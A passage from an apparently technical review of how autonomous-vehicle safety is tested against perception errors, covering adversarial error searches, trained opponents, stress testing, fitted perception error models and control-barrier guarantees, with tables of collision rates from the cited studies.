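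To save time, the other cars repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the ego vehicle. Sadeghi and colleagues found little difference from a full simulation, but their scenarios involved little interaction. These are the results for searches that maximised NDS-t:

| Scenario in CARLA | Missed detections after bisection | Missed detections after random search | Mean position error after random search (m) | Final NDS-t score |
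|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car in the same lane | 172 | 63 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Following a car that overtakes a parked one | 69 | 35 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Overtaking a parked car with oncoming traffic | 63 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| Right turn at a T-junction | 70 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 48 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

The car-following planner drove the first two scenarios and the optimising planner the other three. In the left turn, one missed detection and position errors averaging 12 centimetres were enough to cause a crash. The errors were probably larger than that average when the two cars were close, because the search concentrated them there. They add up to 46 metres over 383 detections, so if they all fell within 20 frames, each would be about 2.3 metres. The search also exploited the tracker, with some errors that shifted a car's position a little further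 at each detection.

In most of the crashes, the altered observations scored above the 99th percentile of what BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar, achieves on real recordings. In most of the crashes found with NDS-t, they scored higher than BEVFusion did on any recording. A high average score therefore does not rule out a crash. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detector, because the search could not add cars that weren't there and left properties such as size and speed exact, an advantage that no real detector has.

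Sadeghi and colleagues then checked how precise the errors had to be to cause a crash. They randomly switched some detections on or off, added noise to the positions, and ran each scenario again. As they made these changes stronger, the share of runs that still ended in a crash fell quickly, while the perception score fell more slowly. The errors that caused crashes were therefore relatively isolated among similar errors that did not. This helps explain why the 100 random samples per scenario had contained none of them.

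### Opponents that learn to cause collisions

More recent work trains a neural network, called the opponent here, to choose the errors while the vehicle drives. An opponent trained only to lower the driving policy's reward may do so by causing delays, as the fault-injection agent at the motorway merge did. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewards its opponent only for collisions. Its method, IGCARL, trains a driving policy against this opponent.

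The ego vehicle has to turn left across oncoming traffic in SUMO, a traffic simulator. It observes its own speed and heading, and the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. At each step, the opponent chooses a target acceleration for the ego vehicle. A second procedure then makes 50 small changes to the observed values to bring the policy's output as close to that target as possible. This procedure uses the network's gradients, so it requires access to the policy's internals, which the search by Sadeghi and colleagues does not.

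Training the driving policy involves two constraints. One keeps the actions it chooses under accurate observations away from those that the opponent's network associates with collisions. The other keeps its actions similar with and without errors. Fan and colleagues compared the result with six other policies. PPO, SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement-learning methods, SAC-Lag and FNI add safety constraints, and DARRL trains against errors that an opponent chooses one step at a time. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, for different limits on the error in each observed value:

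| Policy | No errors | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.03 | Limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 58.7 | 96.5 | 99.0 |
| SAC | 0 | 0.6 | 64.6 | 93.5 |
| TD3 | 22.3 | 34.4 | 45.3 | 76.5 |
| SAC-Lag | 0 | 1.4 | 83.3 | 92.3 |
| FNI | 0 | 9.6 | 49.8 | 93.0 |
| DARRL | 1.5 | 2.5 | 42.8 | 31.8 |
| IGCARL | 0 | 4.0 | 25.5 | 12.8 |

Four policies never crashed with accurate observations but crashed in more than 90% of episodes at the largest error limit. IGCARL did much better than the others at the two larger limits, but at the smallest limit SAC, SAC-Lag and DARRL all had fewer collisions.

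IGCARL and DARRL also crashed less often at an error limit of 0.05 than at 0.03, which is odd because any error allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05. If Fan and colleagues tested the same policies at both limits, the opponent must have missed some of the most harmful errors at 0.05. If they trained new policies for each limit, the two columns contain results for different policies.

The limits are also hard to convert into metres because they presumably apply to rescaled observations. If a value of 1 represents 200 metres, a limit of 0.05 allows a position error of 10 metres, which is large for a car at a junction.

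Fan and colleagues also tested random noise, but measured how much it changed the action, not whether the vehicle crashed. IGCARL's action changed by no more than 0.15, while DARRL's changed by more than 0.2 in a few cases. If actions run from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration, a change of 0.15 is about 1.1 m/s². We cannot tell from these figures how many of the collisions in the table would also have happened with random errors.

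The random noise was probably also much smaller than the opponent's errors. The opponent could change every observed value by up to 0.05. Fan and colleagues drew the noise from a sphere with a radius of 0.05, so the changes to all 26 observed values, taken together as a vector, had a length of 0.05. Each value would typically change by only about 0.01.

Another test suggests that measuring changes in action is a poor substitute for counting collisions, because a policy can be consistently wrong. The test altered the observations in the direction that changes each policy's action fastest, and TD3's actions were the most stable of the six comparison policies. Yet TD3 crashed in 76.5% of episodes against the opponent at the largest limit, and in 22.3% with no errors. A more useful comparison would count collisions under random errors of the same size as the opponent's.

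A few months later, several members of the same group published *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), in which the opponent can alter at most five steps in an episode of up to 30, so it has to learn when to act as well as how. With errors limited to 0.03, the opponent made PPO crash in 82% of episodes. The group's own policy, CARRL, crashed in 3.7% at that limit and in 38.7% at a limit of 0.07. Some of the improvement may come from slower driving, since CARRL averaged 11.0 m/s without errors and PPO 13.0 m/s.

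Wei and colleagues argue that errors at every step are unrealistic because driving has few dangerous moments. That may be true of a deliberate attack, but a misaligned sensor causes an error at every step. Five errors at exactly the five worst moments are also unrealistic for a natural fault, because its timing does not depend on how dangerous the moment is.

### Searching for the most likely crash

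Adaptive stress testing includes probability in the search from the start. Researchers first used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to cars. Their simulated car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour under a rule-based controller. A search algorithm controls both the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's measurements of their positions and speeds. It receives the following rewards:

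- 0 if a collision happens.
- −10,000, and a further −1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian, if the run ends without a collision.
- −log(1 + *M*) at every other step, where *M* measures how unusual the pedestrians' movements and the noise are, in standard deviations from the average.

The large penalty steers the search towards a collision, and the small penalties favour collisions that require little unusual behaviour. Koren and colleagues compared deep reinforcement learning with a tree search. Deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more likely in all three of their scenarios, and in two of them it needed less than 1% as many simulation steps.

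Sensor noise played almost no part in these collisions. The pedestrians' movements mostly determined how likely each collision was, and the better solutions contained hardly any noise. In two of the three scenarios, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian, who turned towards the car. Only the third exposed a fault in the controller, which ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road.

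A year later, Kuutti and colleagues objected mainly that the search reveals little about the car if the pedestrian is to blame for most of the collisions. They also objected that Koren and colleagues had tested only a simple rule-based controller. With their own alternative, the trained lead car described earlier, they found a specific flaw in the imitation-learning controller. It kept accelerating whenever the gap exceeded two seconds, even if the car ahead was already braking hard.

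*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) changes the reward to account for whether the car is to blame for a collision. It uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules that define a proper response to a dangerous situation, such as how hard a car must brake once the gap is too short. A collision counts as a success for the search only if the car responded improperly for more than a chosen share of the time steps.

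The most common type of collision under the original reward was not the car's fault. Under the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and for more than a quarter of the run in most of them. In one example, sensor noise caused the car to drive straight into a pedestrian without stopping.

This only partly answers the objection when a state error causes the crash. The rules apply to the car's movements in the true state, so they can show that the car as a whole should have braked, but not that the controller should have braked given the observations it received. An engineer might have to fix the sensors rather than the controller.

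A second problem is that the search tends to find the same crash repeatedly. In a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, all 25 failures that Corso and colleagues found with the original reward involved a pedestrian moving too close to a stopped car. When they added a reward for failures that differ from earlier ones, four failures involved a car coming too close to a pedestrian and six involved the cars coming too close to each other, but a pedestrian still caused the other 15. Similarly, the lead car that Kuutti and colleagues trained learned one way of causing crashes in each training run, and often a different one in the next.

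Newer methods use diffusion models to try to reproduce the whole range of likely crashes. These neural networks turn random numbers into realistic samples through a series of small corrections. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains such a model to generate sensor noise that causes collisions, and up to 21.34% of its samples did so. This percentage measures how efficient the search is, not how often the vehicle would crash. The model also covered the range of real failures better than the cross-entropy method, an older technique that repeatedly samples near the most dangerous errors found so far. In one scenario, the diffusion model scored 0.43 for coverage and the older method scored 0.24. The older method concentrated on some failures that were rare in the true distribution.

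A single model can still fail to cover some situations. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a similar generator for a four-way intersection. Failures were much more common when the other car came from the north, and these cases soon dominated the training data, so the researchers had to train a separate model for each direction.

### Whether these crashes are too unlikely to matter

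A crash that requires particular errors at precise moments may never happen on a real road. Sadeghi and colleagues' measurements support this objection. They found that the errors that caused crashes were isolated, meaning that a slightly different error would usually have done no harm.

Preparing for the worst case can also make a controller too cautious. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, studied a defence that tracks every state the agent could be in and takes the action with the best worst-case outcome. Choosing actions this way provided most of the robustness in two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, but it could be overly cautious when no opponent was altering the observed state. These are toy problems, but a car using this defence could have the same difficulty.

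Some methods restrict the search to plausible errors. Adaptive stress testing penalises unlikely noise, and Sadeghi and colleagues require a high perception score. They also calculated how likely the errors they found were under a statistical model of the mistakes made by the detector BEVFusion. The errors ranked between the 95th and 99th percentiles of likelihood compared with BEVFusion's output on real recordings.

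A sequence of errors can be far more likely than most others and still be very unlikely to happen. Suppose a detector independently misses a car in 10% of frames. Over 100 frames, a particular sequence with a single miss is nearly 400 million times as likely as a particular sequence with ten misses, the typical number, but its probability is still only about three in a million. Sequences with few errors will tend to rank high simply because each miss is less likely than a detection. The chance of a crash is the combined probability of all the sequences that cause one, which Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge they cannot calculate.

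The likelihood also depends on the assumed error model. Koren and colleagues treat the noise at each step as independent, which makes persistent errors seem almost impossible. Under an independent Gaussian model, ten successive errors of two standard deviations have a probability density about 500 million times lower than ten errors of zero. If the ten errors are instead modelled as one constant error from a misaligned sensor, the density is only about seven times lower. A search that penalises unlikely noise with an independent model will therefore avoid constant biases, which are among the more common sensor faults.

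*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) searches for errors in the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. Instead of measuring the real noise, it treats the noise model as an upper limit on how bad the perception system may be, so a crash means that this limit is too loose for the planner. This is a sensible way to specify a perception system, but a noise model cannot easily serve as an upper limit in every respect. A real sensor's errors might be smaller than the model's and still be more dangerous because they last longer.

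The other reply is to stop estimating the probability of a crash and use the search to find faults. Sadeghi and colleagues compare their method to fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program unusual inputs to see what breaks. A controller that ignores pedestrians at the kerb or accelerates towards a braking car needs fixing, and an engineer can fix it without knowing how often the fault would cause a crash. This seems the stronger reply, at least when the search reveals a reason for the crash. An isolated crash with no clear cause is harder to act on, because correcting the controller's response to one sequence of errors may not change its response to many others.

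On this view, PPO's 99% collision rate against the IGCARL opponent measures how easily an opponent can mislead that policy, and is almost no guide to how often the policy would crash with an ordinary sensor. Even errors with a low probability can cause regular crashes in a large fleet. If the dangerous errors had a combined probability of one in ten million per junction crossing, a fleet that made a million crossings a day would have such a crash about every ten days.

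## Error models fitted to real perception systems

To favour plausible errors when searching for harmful ones, a tester needs to know which errors a real perception system makes. Perception error models, each fitted to one system, provide this information. But a model reproduces only the properties its designers chose to fit, and these often do not include how long errors last.

### Building a model from recorded drives

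The tester starts with recorded drives in which people have labelled the true position of every vehicle, runs the detector on the sensor data, and matches each box it produces to a labelled vehicle. Unmatched vehicles are missed detections, unmatched boxes are false detections, and the offset between a matched pair is a position error. The tester then groups the results by conditions such as distance, occlusion and weather, and fits a miss rate and an error distribution for each combination of conditions.

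Suppose this gave the following results for cars. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Condition | Labelled frames | Missed | Miss rate | Average error (m) | Standard deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m, fully visible, dry | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 30–40 m, half hidden, dry | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | +0.4 | 0.9 |
| 30–40 m, half hidden, rain | 40 | 14 | 35% | +0.9 | 1.6 |

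To find out how long cars stay missing, the tester also counts how often they change between detected and missing from one frame to the next. In the second row, suppose a detected car goes missing in the next frame 5% of the time and a missing car reappears 20% of the time. These rates give the 20% miss rate and an average absence of five frames.

Now a simulated car drives 35 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, half hidden, in dry weather. At each step, the simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1 to decide whether the car is in the list. If it is, the simulator also draws a position error:

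| Step | Random number | Outcome | Error (m) | Observed distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | Above 0.05, so the car stays in the list | +1.1 | 36.1 |
| 2 | 0.03 | Below 0.05, so the car goes missing | – | – |
| 3 | 0.48 | Above 0.20, so the car stays missing | – | – |
| 4 | 0.11 | Below 0.20, so the car reappears | −0.3 | 34.7 |

The duration of an absence depends on the length of a time step. In nuScenes, a public dataset that several of these models use, the labels are half a second apart, so an absence of five frames would last 2.5 seconds. If the simulator runs at ten steps a second and applies the same 20% chance of ending an absence at each step, the average absence shrinks to half a second. The tester would have to lower the chance to about 4.5% per step to keep absences at roughly their original length.

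The rule for matching detected boxes to real objects also affects the result. Piazzoni et al. (2023) accept a match if the box and the object are up to 10 metres apart. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (Zhu and Feng, 2025) requires an overlap of more than 50%, measured as the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. For a car 4.5 metres long, an otherwise perfect box fails this test once it is 1.5 metres too far forward. A box three metres too far forward counts as a three-metre position error under the first rule, but as both a missed detection and a false one under the second. Zhu and Feng's model leaves out false detections, so in their simulation the car would go undetected.

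### Three sensor set-ups in the same traffic

Piazzoni and colleagues built their models from the nuScenes dataset, which contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. They ran the recordings through the perception software of Apollo, the driving system they had tested in 2020. One model used only the front camera, another only the lidar, and a third the camera, lidar and radar together.

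The error model divides the area around the vehicle into 30-degree sectors and rings 10 metres deep, and divides each zone further by four levels of object visibility. Each combination has seven fitted parameters. Two set the probabilities that an object goes missing or reappears. The other five are the means, standard deviations and correlation of a Gaussian error in distance and direction. The distance error is a ratio, so an error of 5% is one metre at 20 metres and two metres at 40. Where a zone contains few objects, a smoothing method pulls its parameters towards the average of the neighbouring zones.

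Piazzoni and colleagues then connected each model to the SVL driving simulator, with Apollo 5.0 driving the car. They ran each of three scenarios 500 times per model and treated a distance of less than one metre as being as serious as a collision. These are the shares of runs in which that happened:

| Scenario | Camera only | Lidar only | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
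| The ego vehicle catches up with a car at 7 m/s | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

One would not have predicted this from the camera's detection rate, which fell more slowly with distance for objects ahead than the rates of the other two set-ups. Apollo also detected the pedestrian about as often with the camera as with lidar. Piazzoni and colleagues attribute the result to large errors in the camera's position estimates, which kept Apollo from recognising the coming collision. In the combined scenario, the car ahead made Apollo drive more slowly, which reduced the risk of hitting the pedestrian.

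These results are for one camera and one version of Apollo's software, so they are weak evidence about cameras in general, and they are now out of date. They also can't show whether adding a camera and radar to lidar helps, because neither set-up with lidar had any failures.

The error model may have made the camera look worse than it was, because it draws each position error independently at each step, around an average fixed for the zone. If the standard deviation were two metres, a pedestrian's observed position would typically jump by 2.8 metres between steps, about twice as far as a person walks in a second. Apollo might then have been unable to estimate the pedestrian's direction of travel. A real camera's errors probably change more smoothly, which would make the direction easier to estimate but could leave the position wrong for longer.

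### What detection scores leave out

Researchers usually compare detectors by average precision, which summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are false. Piazzoni and colleagues give four reasons why such scores measure safety poorly. A score does not distinguish missing an object for one long period from missing it for many short ones. It treats a box that is a metre too close the same as one that is a metre too far, although only the second might make the vehicle brake too late. It gives a parked car behind the vehicle the same weight as a pedestrian in front. Finally, the danger of an error depends on the driving policy, since policies may differ in whether they cope better with false detections or wrong classes.

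A better score could address the first three problems but not the fourth, which is their main argument for testing the perception errors and the driving policy together.

More recent work has tried to measure how many errors matter. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) rate a false detection by the speed a vehicle would lose in braking for it, and a missed object by the hardest braking it would demand. They also calculate the steering needed to avoid a collision. On the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their criticality thresholds. That share depends on the thresholds chosen, and they state that the measures cannot replace closed-loop tests. Still, if most errors are harmless, a detector could improve its score substantially without making the vehicle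 any safer.

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compares a low-compute detector with a full one by their effect on a planner's decisions. In its open-loop test, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed received the vehicle tracks that each detector would report at 1,440 moments from nuPlan recordings. The choice of detector changed the planner's combined safety measure at only 45 of those moments, and at 20 of the 45 the full detector apparently made the plan less safe.

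### Generating whole sets of boxes

The models described so far treat each real vehicle separately, so they can't add a vehicle that isn't there or report the same one more than once. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll et al., 2024) points out that camera-only detectors often report one vehicle several times, placing boxes at different depths along the same line of sight.

Real errors can also affect groups of objects together. In one example in *EMPERROR*, a detector misjudges the orientations of a group of parked cars, and a per-object model fails to reproduce the pattern. Position errors can also be shared. Suppose two cars are eight metres apart and each has a position error with a standard deviation of two metres. If the error is the same for both, the observed gap is still eight metres. If the errors are independent, the observed gap has a standard deviation of 2.8 metres, and a planner might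 try to enter a gap that is actually too small.

EMPERROR is a neural network that generates all the boxes for a scene at once, in these steps:

1. The network receives the true state of every object and a map. It sets up one slot for each real object and 128 extra slots for false detections.
2. It compares the slots with each other and with the map, and calculates a probability distribution over 32 hidden numbers for each slot. These numbers determine the pattern of errors.
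3. It draws the hidden numbers from that distribution.
4. A second part of the network turns the slots and the hidden numbers into boxes, each with a position, size, heading, velocity and confidence. A slot with a confidence near zero produces no box, so a real object can go missing and an extra slot can stay unused.

During training, another part of the network uses the detector's actual output and learns which hidden numbers would reproduce it. Training pushes the distribution in step 2 towards the one calculated with the detector's output. After training, the network needs only the true scene and the map, and can generate many different sets of boxes for the same scene.

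Hanselmann and colleagues fitted the model to three camera-based detectors, DETR3D, BEVFormer and StreamPETR, using nuScenes. To measure how well it imitates them, they plotted precision and the average errors at every level of recall, meaning the share of real objects found, and calculated the area between the detector's curve and the model's. A perfect imitation would score zero. In the table, the first number in each cell is EMPERROR's score and the second is the best score of any simpler model for that measure:

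| Detector | Precision | Position error | Orientation error | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.038 / 0.052 | 0.053 / 0.116 | 0.060 / 0.059 | 0.133 / 0.204 |
| BEVFormer | 0.046 / 0.068 | 0.069 / 0.142 | 0.069 / 0.061 | 0.044 / 0.145 |
| StreamPETR | 0.056 / 0.066 | 0.109 / 0.122 | 0.087 / 0.088 | 0.046 / 0.089 |

EMPERROR is clearly better than the simpler models on precision and velocity, and much better on position for two of the detectors. The best simpler model is slightly better on orientation for DETR3D and BEVFormer, although Hanselmann and colleagues describe EMPERROR's improvement as consistent across all measures. Removing the slots for false detections raises the difference in position error for DETR3D from 0.053 to 0.115, about the same as for the simpler models.

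These scores compare averages over the whole dataset. A model could match every curve and still assign errors to the wrong cars, so it is also useful to check how its errors affect a planner.

### Searching the model for harmful boxes

The planner in this test is a neural network trained to imitate human drivers. It receives the boxes, a map, the vehicle's speed and an instruction to turn or go straight, and returns a path for the next three seconds. Hanselmann and colleagues trained a separate version on the output of each detector, so each planner had already learned to drive with that detector's usual errors.

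The search for harmful boxes started from the most likely hidden numbers and changed them in small steps to bring the planned path closer to another vehicle. A penalty kept the numbers from becoming too improbable, and none could move more than a set number of standard deviations from its average. The search stopped when the path hit another vehicle or after 100 steps. It could then start again with a different target vehicle, up to five times per scene. Like the IGCARL opponent, the search needs the planner's gradients.

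The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the planned path collided with something:

| Detector | Real detector output | Most likely model output | Search, limit 1 | Search, limit 2 | Search, limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40 | 3.56 | 4.27 | 5.09 | 5.88 |
| BEVFormer | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 | 5.27 | 6.20 |
| StreamPETR | 3.40 | 3.58 | 4.77 | 5.35 | 6.28 |

The first two columns are close, which supports the claim that the model is a reasonable substitute for the detectors, at least in total. The totals don't show whether the planner collided in the same scenes.

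The headline result, a rise of up to 85%, is the increase in BEVFormer's collision rate from 3.36% to 6.20%. This is 2.84 percentage points, or about one extra collision in every 35 scenes. The search found no collision in almost 94% of scenes. The IGCARL opponent caused far more collisions, but it could alter the observations at every step of a closed-loop drive and did not have to imitate a real detector.

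Part of the increase may come from the number of attempts, since the baseline uses a single set of boxes per scene while the search could check up to 500. Keeping the worst of 500 random sets from the model would also have raised the collision rate, and comparing that rate with the search's would show how much the search itself contributes.

This was an open-loop test with replayed traffic, so it can't show whether the planner would have corrected its mistake at the next observation or repeated it. Many of the harmful errors caused sudden braking or acceleration, and some of the collisions after braking may be artifacts of the replayed traffic.

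Open-loop rankings can also change when the vehicle drives in closed loop. *Closing the Loop* (2025) tested software that predicts where other vehicles will go, and one small model ranked fifth by prediction accuracy but gave the best closed-loop driving. We therefore can't tell from *EMPERROR* how often its errors would cause a crash in a complete drive, or which of the three detectors would be the safest to drive with.

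It is also hard to judge how plausible the harmful boxes are. Each slot has 32 hidden numbers, and the limit of three standard deviations applies to each number separately. Compared with the most likely draw, a typical random draw has a probability density about ten million times lower, and a draw with all 32 numbers at the limit would have a density about 10⁶² times lower. The penalty is meant to prevent such extremes. Hanselmann and colleagues also compared the errors in successful attacks with DETR3D's real errors on the same recordings, and found that the attack errors were about the same size or smaller. This is good evidence that the individual errors are ordinary, but an unusual combination of ordinary errors would pass the same check.

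### How far a fitted model applies

Piazzoni and colleagues hold that a perception error model is valid only if the vehicle behaves the same with the model as with the real perception system. For a model fitted to real data, checking this properly would require test drives. Comparing the size and distribution of the modelled and real errors is easier, but they consider it less effective.

Even an accurate model describes one detector with one set of sensors. Zhu and Feng measured how often the same lidar detector, CenterPoint, missed vehicles in nuScenes and in CARLA, after training it separately for each:

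| Distance (m) | Missed in nuScenes | Missed in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 10–20 | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| 20–30 | 22.6% | 11.4% |
| 30–40 | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| 40–50 | 64.7% | 18.5% |

The CARLA data came from a simulated, noise-free 64-beam lidar on a highway, and the nuScenes data came from a real 32-beam lidar in dense city traffic, so the gap is unsurprising. A tester who used the CARLA figures for the nuScenes vehicle would assume that it detects most cars at 45 metres, when it actually misses nearly two-thirds of them. New sensors or a new version of the detector would also require a new fit.

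Zhu and Feng omit false detections partly because these are less common than missed ones. In their nuScenes data, the detector averaged 2.65 false boxes and 3.30 missed vehicles per frame, so they leave out a large share of the errors.

Rare errors are harder to fit because there are few examples. The nuScenes dataset contains about five and a half hours of driving, so a fault that appears once in 100 hours has only about a 5% chance of occurring in it. Smoothing can't recover such a fault, because it fills zones that have little data with the average of their neighbours, and a Gaussian distribution makes very large errors almost impossible. A model fitted this way will be more reliable for everyday errors than for the unusual ones that matter more in a safety test.

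Data are scarce for bad weather, and neither EMPERROR nor the models of Piazzoni and colleagues take weather as an input. In *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving*, Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026), from Volvo Cars and two partners, calculate the errors from physics instead. Their model estimates how much contrast a camera image loses to fog, spray and darkness, and uses that loss to estimate the chance that the camera misses a vehicle. It also estimates how blur changes a vehicle's apparent size and distance. They have not yet calibrated the model against real sensors, so its failure rates are informed assumptions.

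The error model was tested in closed loop with a driver-assistance function. In darkness, detections of the vehicle ahead repeatedly dropped out for short periods, with almost no effect on braking. In fog and rain, the car's speed also stayed nearly the same, but its acceleration fluctuated.

The effect was larger in the third scenario. As one car pulled out from behind another, the model sometimes merged the two into a single wide box that appeared closer than it should, and the ego vehicle braked unnecessarily. A model that treats each vehicle separately would not have produced this error.

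### Errors that last

EMPERROR generates the boxes for a single moment. If a tester draws new hidden numbers at every step, a car's box could be two metres too far forward at one step and missing at the next, and false boxes could appear and vanish at random. Keeping the same hidden numbers for several steps would make the errors more persistent, but the fit doesn't determine how long to keep them.

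The model by Fei and colleagues may have a similar weakness. At every step, it calculates the probability of a failure from the current conditions and then draws at random whether one occurs. If each draw is independent of the last, long gaps will be rare, and the harmless gaps in the darkness test are little evidence of what a longer one would do.

Zhu and Feng's results show how much the pattern of missed detections can matter. Their model, MIDAR, predicts which vehicles CenterPoint will miss from the positions and sizes of all the vehicles nearby. MIDAR has no memory, but its missed detections tend to persist because a car behind a lorry stays hidden for as long as the lorry is in the way. Zhu and Feng compared MIDAR with random misses at the same average rate for each distance.

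Zhu and Feng simulated a junction in Singapore where the traffic lights responded to what a few automated vehicles could detect. Vehicles waited an average of 58.1 seconds with perfect detection, 63.6 seconds with random misses and 76.8 seconds with MIDAR, in which misses depend on the traffic. They suggest that a lasting blind area makes the signal controller underestimate the queue, whereas vehicles missed at random soon reappear.

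Unlike that experiment, a second one included a real detector for comparison. Zhu and Feng reconstructed the paths of vehicles on a simulated highway from partial observations. The average position error was 1.52 metres with both CenterPoint's actual output and MIDAR, but 1.37 metres with random misses. Neither experiment tested a driving controller, so the size of the effect on collisions is unknown.

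Whether missed detections are independent or clustered could make a large difference to a controller, and an error model fitted only to the miss rate would not capture it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle approaching a stopped car. Its tracker loses the car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash. Suppose the detector misses the car in 10% of frames overall. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the car in any given 14 consecutive frames is one in 100 trillion. If a missed car has only a 5% chance of being detected again in each following frame, the chance is about one in 20.

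Piazzoni and colleagues cite two fitted models with memory, from 2018 and 2019, in which errors in location and size depend on earlier ones, but both use a private dataset. Their own model includes memory for missed detections but not for position errors. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combines random jumps, measurement noise and a bounded bias in one set of equations, but it does so to analyse and design controllers rather than to imitate a particular detector. None of the models from 2025 and 2026 discussed here is both fitted to a real detector and explicit about how that detector's errors develop over time.

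Measurements of real sensors suggest that this is a serious omission. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, describes real sensor noise as often correlated in time and dependent on motion, temperature and lighting. *MVSim-SLAM-Bench* (2026) gives an example from two real lidars. When a laser beam hits the edge of an object, part of it can continue to the surface behind, and the sensor may report a point between the two. If this happened at random, only 2 to 4% of the pixels along edges would never show such a point. With the sensors standing still, the measured figures were 52% and 56%, so the same pixels tended to be right or wrong every time. These errors are in single laser points, and a detector may reduce them or turn them into a lasting shift of the whole box.

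Fitting the persistence of position errors is not difficult in principle, because the tester already has each car's error in successive frames, and the correlation between them gives φ for the slow-drift model. But the labels would have to be closer together than in nuScenes, where they are half a second apart. If errors have a correlation time of 0.2 seconds, the correlation between errors at successive labels is only about 0.08, so they would look almost independent even though they last for several steps of the controller.

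## Guarantees for errors of limited size

A designer who doesn't know how a sensor's errors develop over time can still try to prove that the vehicle stays safe under every sequence of errors, as long as none exceeds a limit. Such a proof would cover independent errors, constant biases and errors chosen by an opponent. It supports a stronger claim than a test does, although researchers use the word "robust" for both claims.

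### Three meanings of "robust"

A controller is robust in the weakest sense if it performs well on average when a simulator draws the errors at random, but it may still crash in rare cases. A stronger claim is that it survives the worst errors found by a search or a trained opponent, though a better search may find an error that earlier ones missed. The strongest claim is a proof that the controller is safe for every error up to a bound ε. This rules out rare crashes and missed errors within that bound, but only if the real vehicle behaves like the mathematical model in the proof. It does not cover larger errors.

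In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compared random sampling with a proof. A simulated rover drives around obstacles in the dark at 1 m/s, and the possible error in its estimated position grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction. From each of many starting states, they ran 10,000 simulations with random errors. They also calculated the worst outcome that errors within the limit could cause. The random runs missed many starting states from which a collision was possible. More runs would probably not have helped much, since the results had settled within the first 1,000. Random errors partly cancel out, but a collision may require them all to push the rover the same way.

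### The safety condition in Safe-RMM

Safe-RMM's guarantee depends on a control barrier function, a number *b* that is positive while the vehicle is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. If the vehicle must stay at least 10 metres behind the car ahead, *b* can be the gap minus 10. In its simplest form, the barrier condition limits how fast *b* may fall:

rate of change of *b* ≥ −κ*b*

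With κ at 0.5 per second, a vehicle with four metres to spare may close the gap at up to 2 m/s, and one with nothing to spare must not close it at all. A vehicle that starts safe and always satisfies the condition stays safe. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) describes a common approach, a safety filter that changes the desired action as little as possible to satisfy the condition. Safe-RMM instead makes the condition a constraint in its model predictive control.

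The controller receives only the observed state *ŝ*, so the true state could be anything within ε of it. As *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) explains, the condition then has to hold for the whole set of possible states. The robust condition in Safe-RMM requires an action that satisfies

rate of change of *b*(*ŝ* − *e*) + κ*b*(*ŝ* − *e*) ≥ 0 for every error *e* of size up to ε

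If the required gap is 10 metres and the largest permitted error, ε, is 5.5 metres, the observed gap must be at least 15.5 metres. The true gap is then at least 10 metres for any permitted error. An error of 7 metres could reduce the true gap to 8.5 metres, which is below the required 10 metres but still not a collision.

Errors in speed make the condition stricter. For the proof, Zhang and colleagues cite Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles Using Trust-Aware Robust Event-Triggered Control*. In that work, the required gap is a fixed distance plus the ego vehicle's speed multiplied by a reaction time. With 4 metres and 0.6 seconds, it is 10 metres at 10 m/s. The barrier condition then sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration:

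acceleration ≤ [speed of the car ahead − own speed + κ(gap − required gap)] / 0.6

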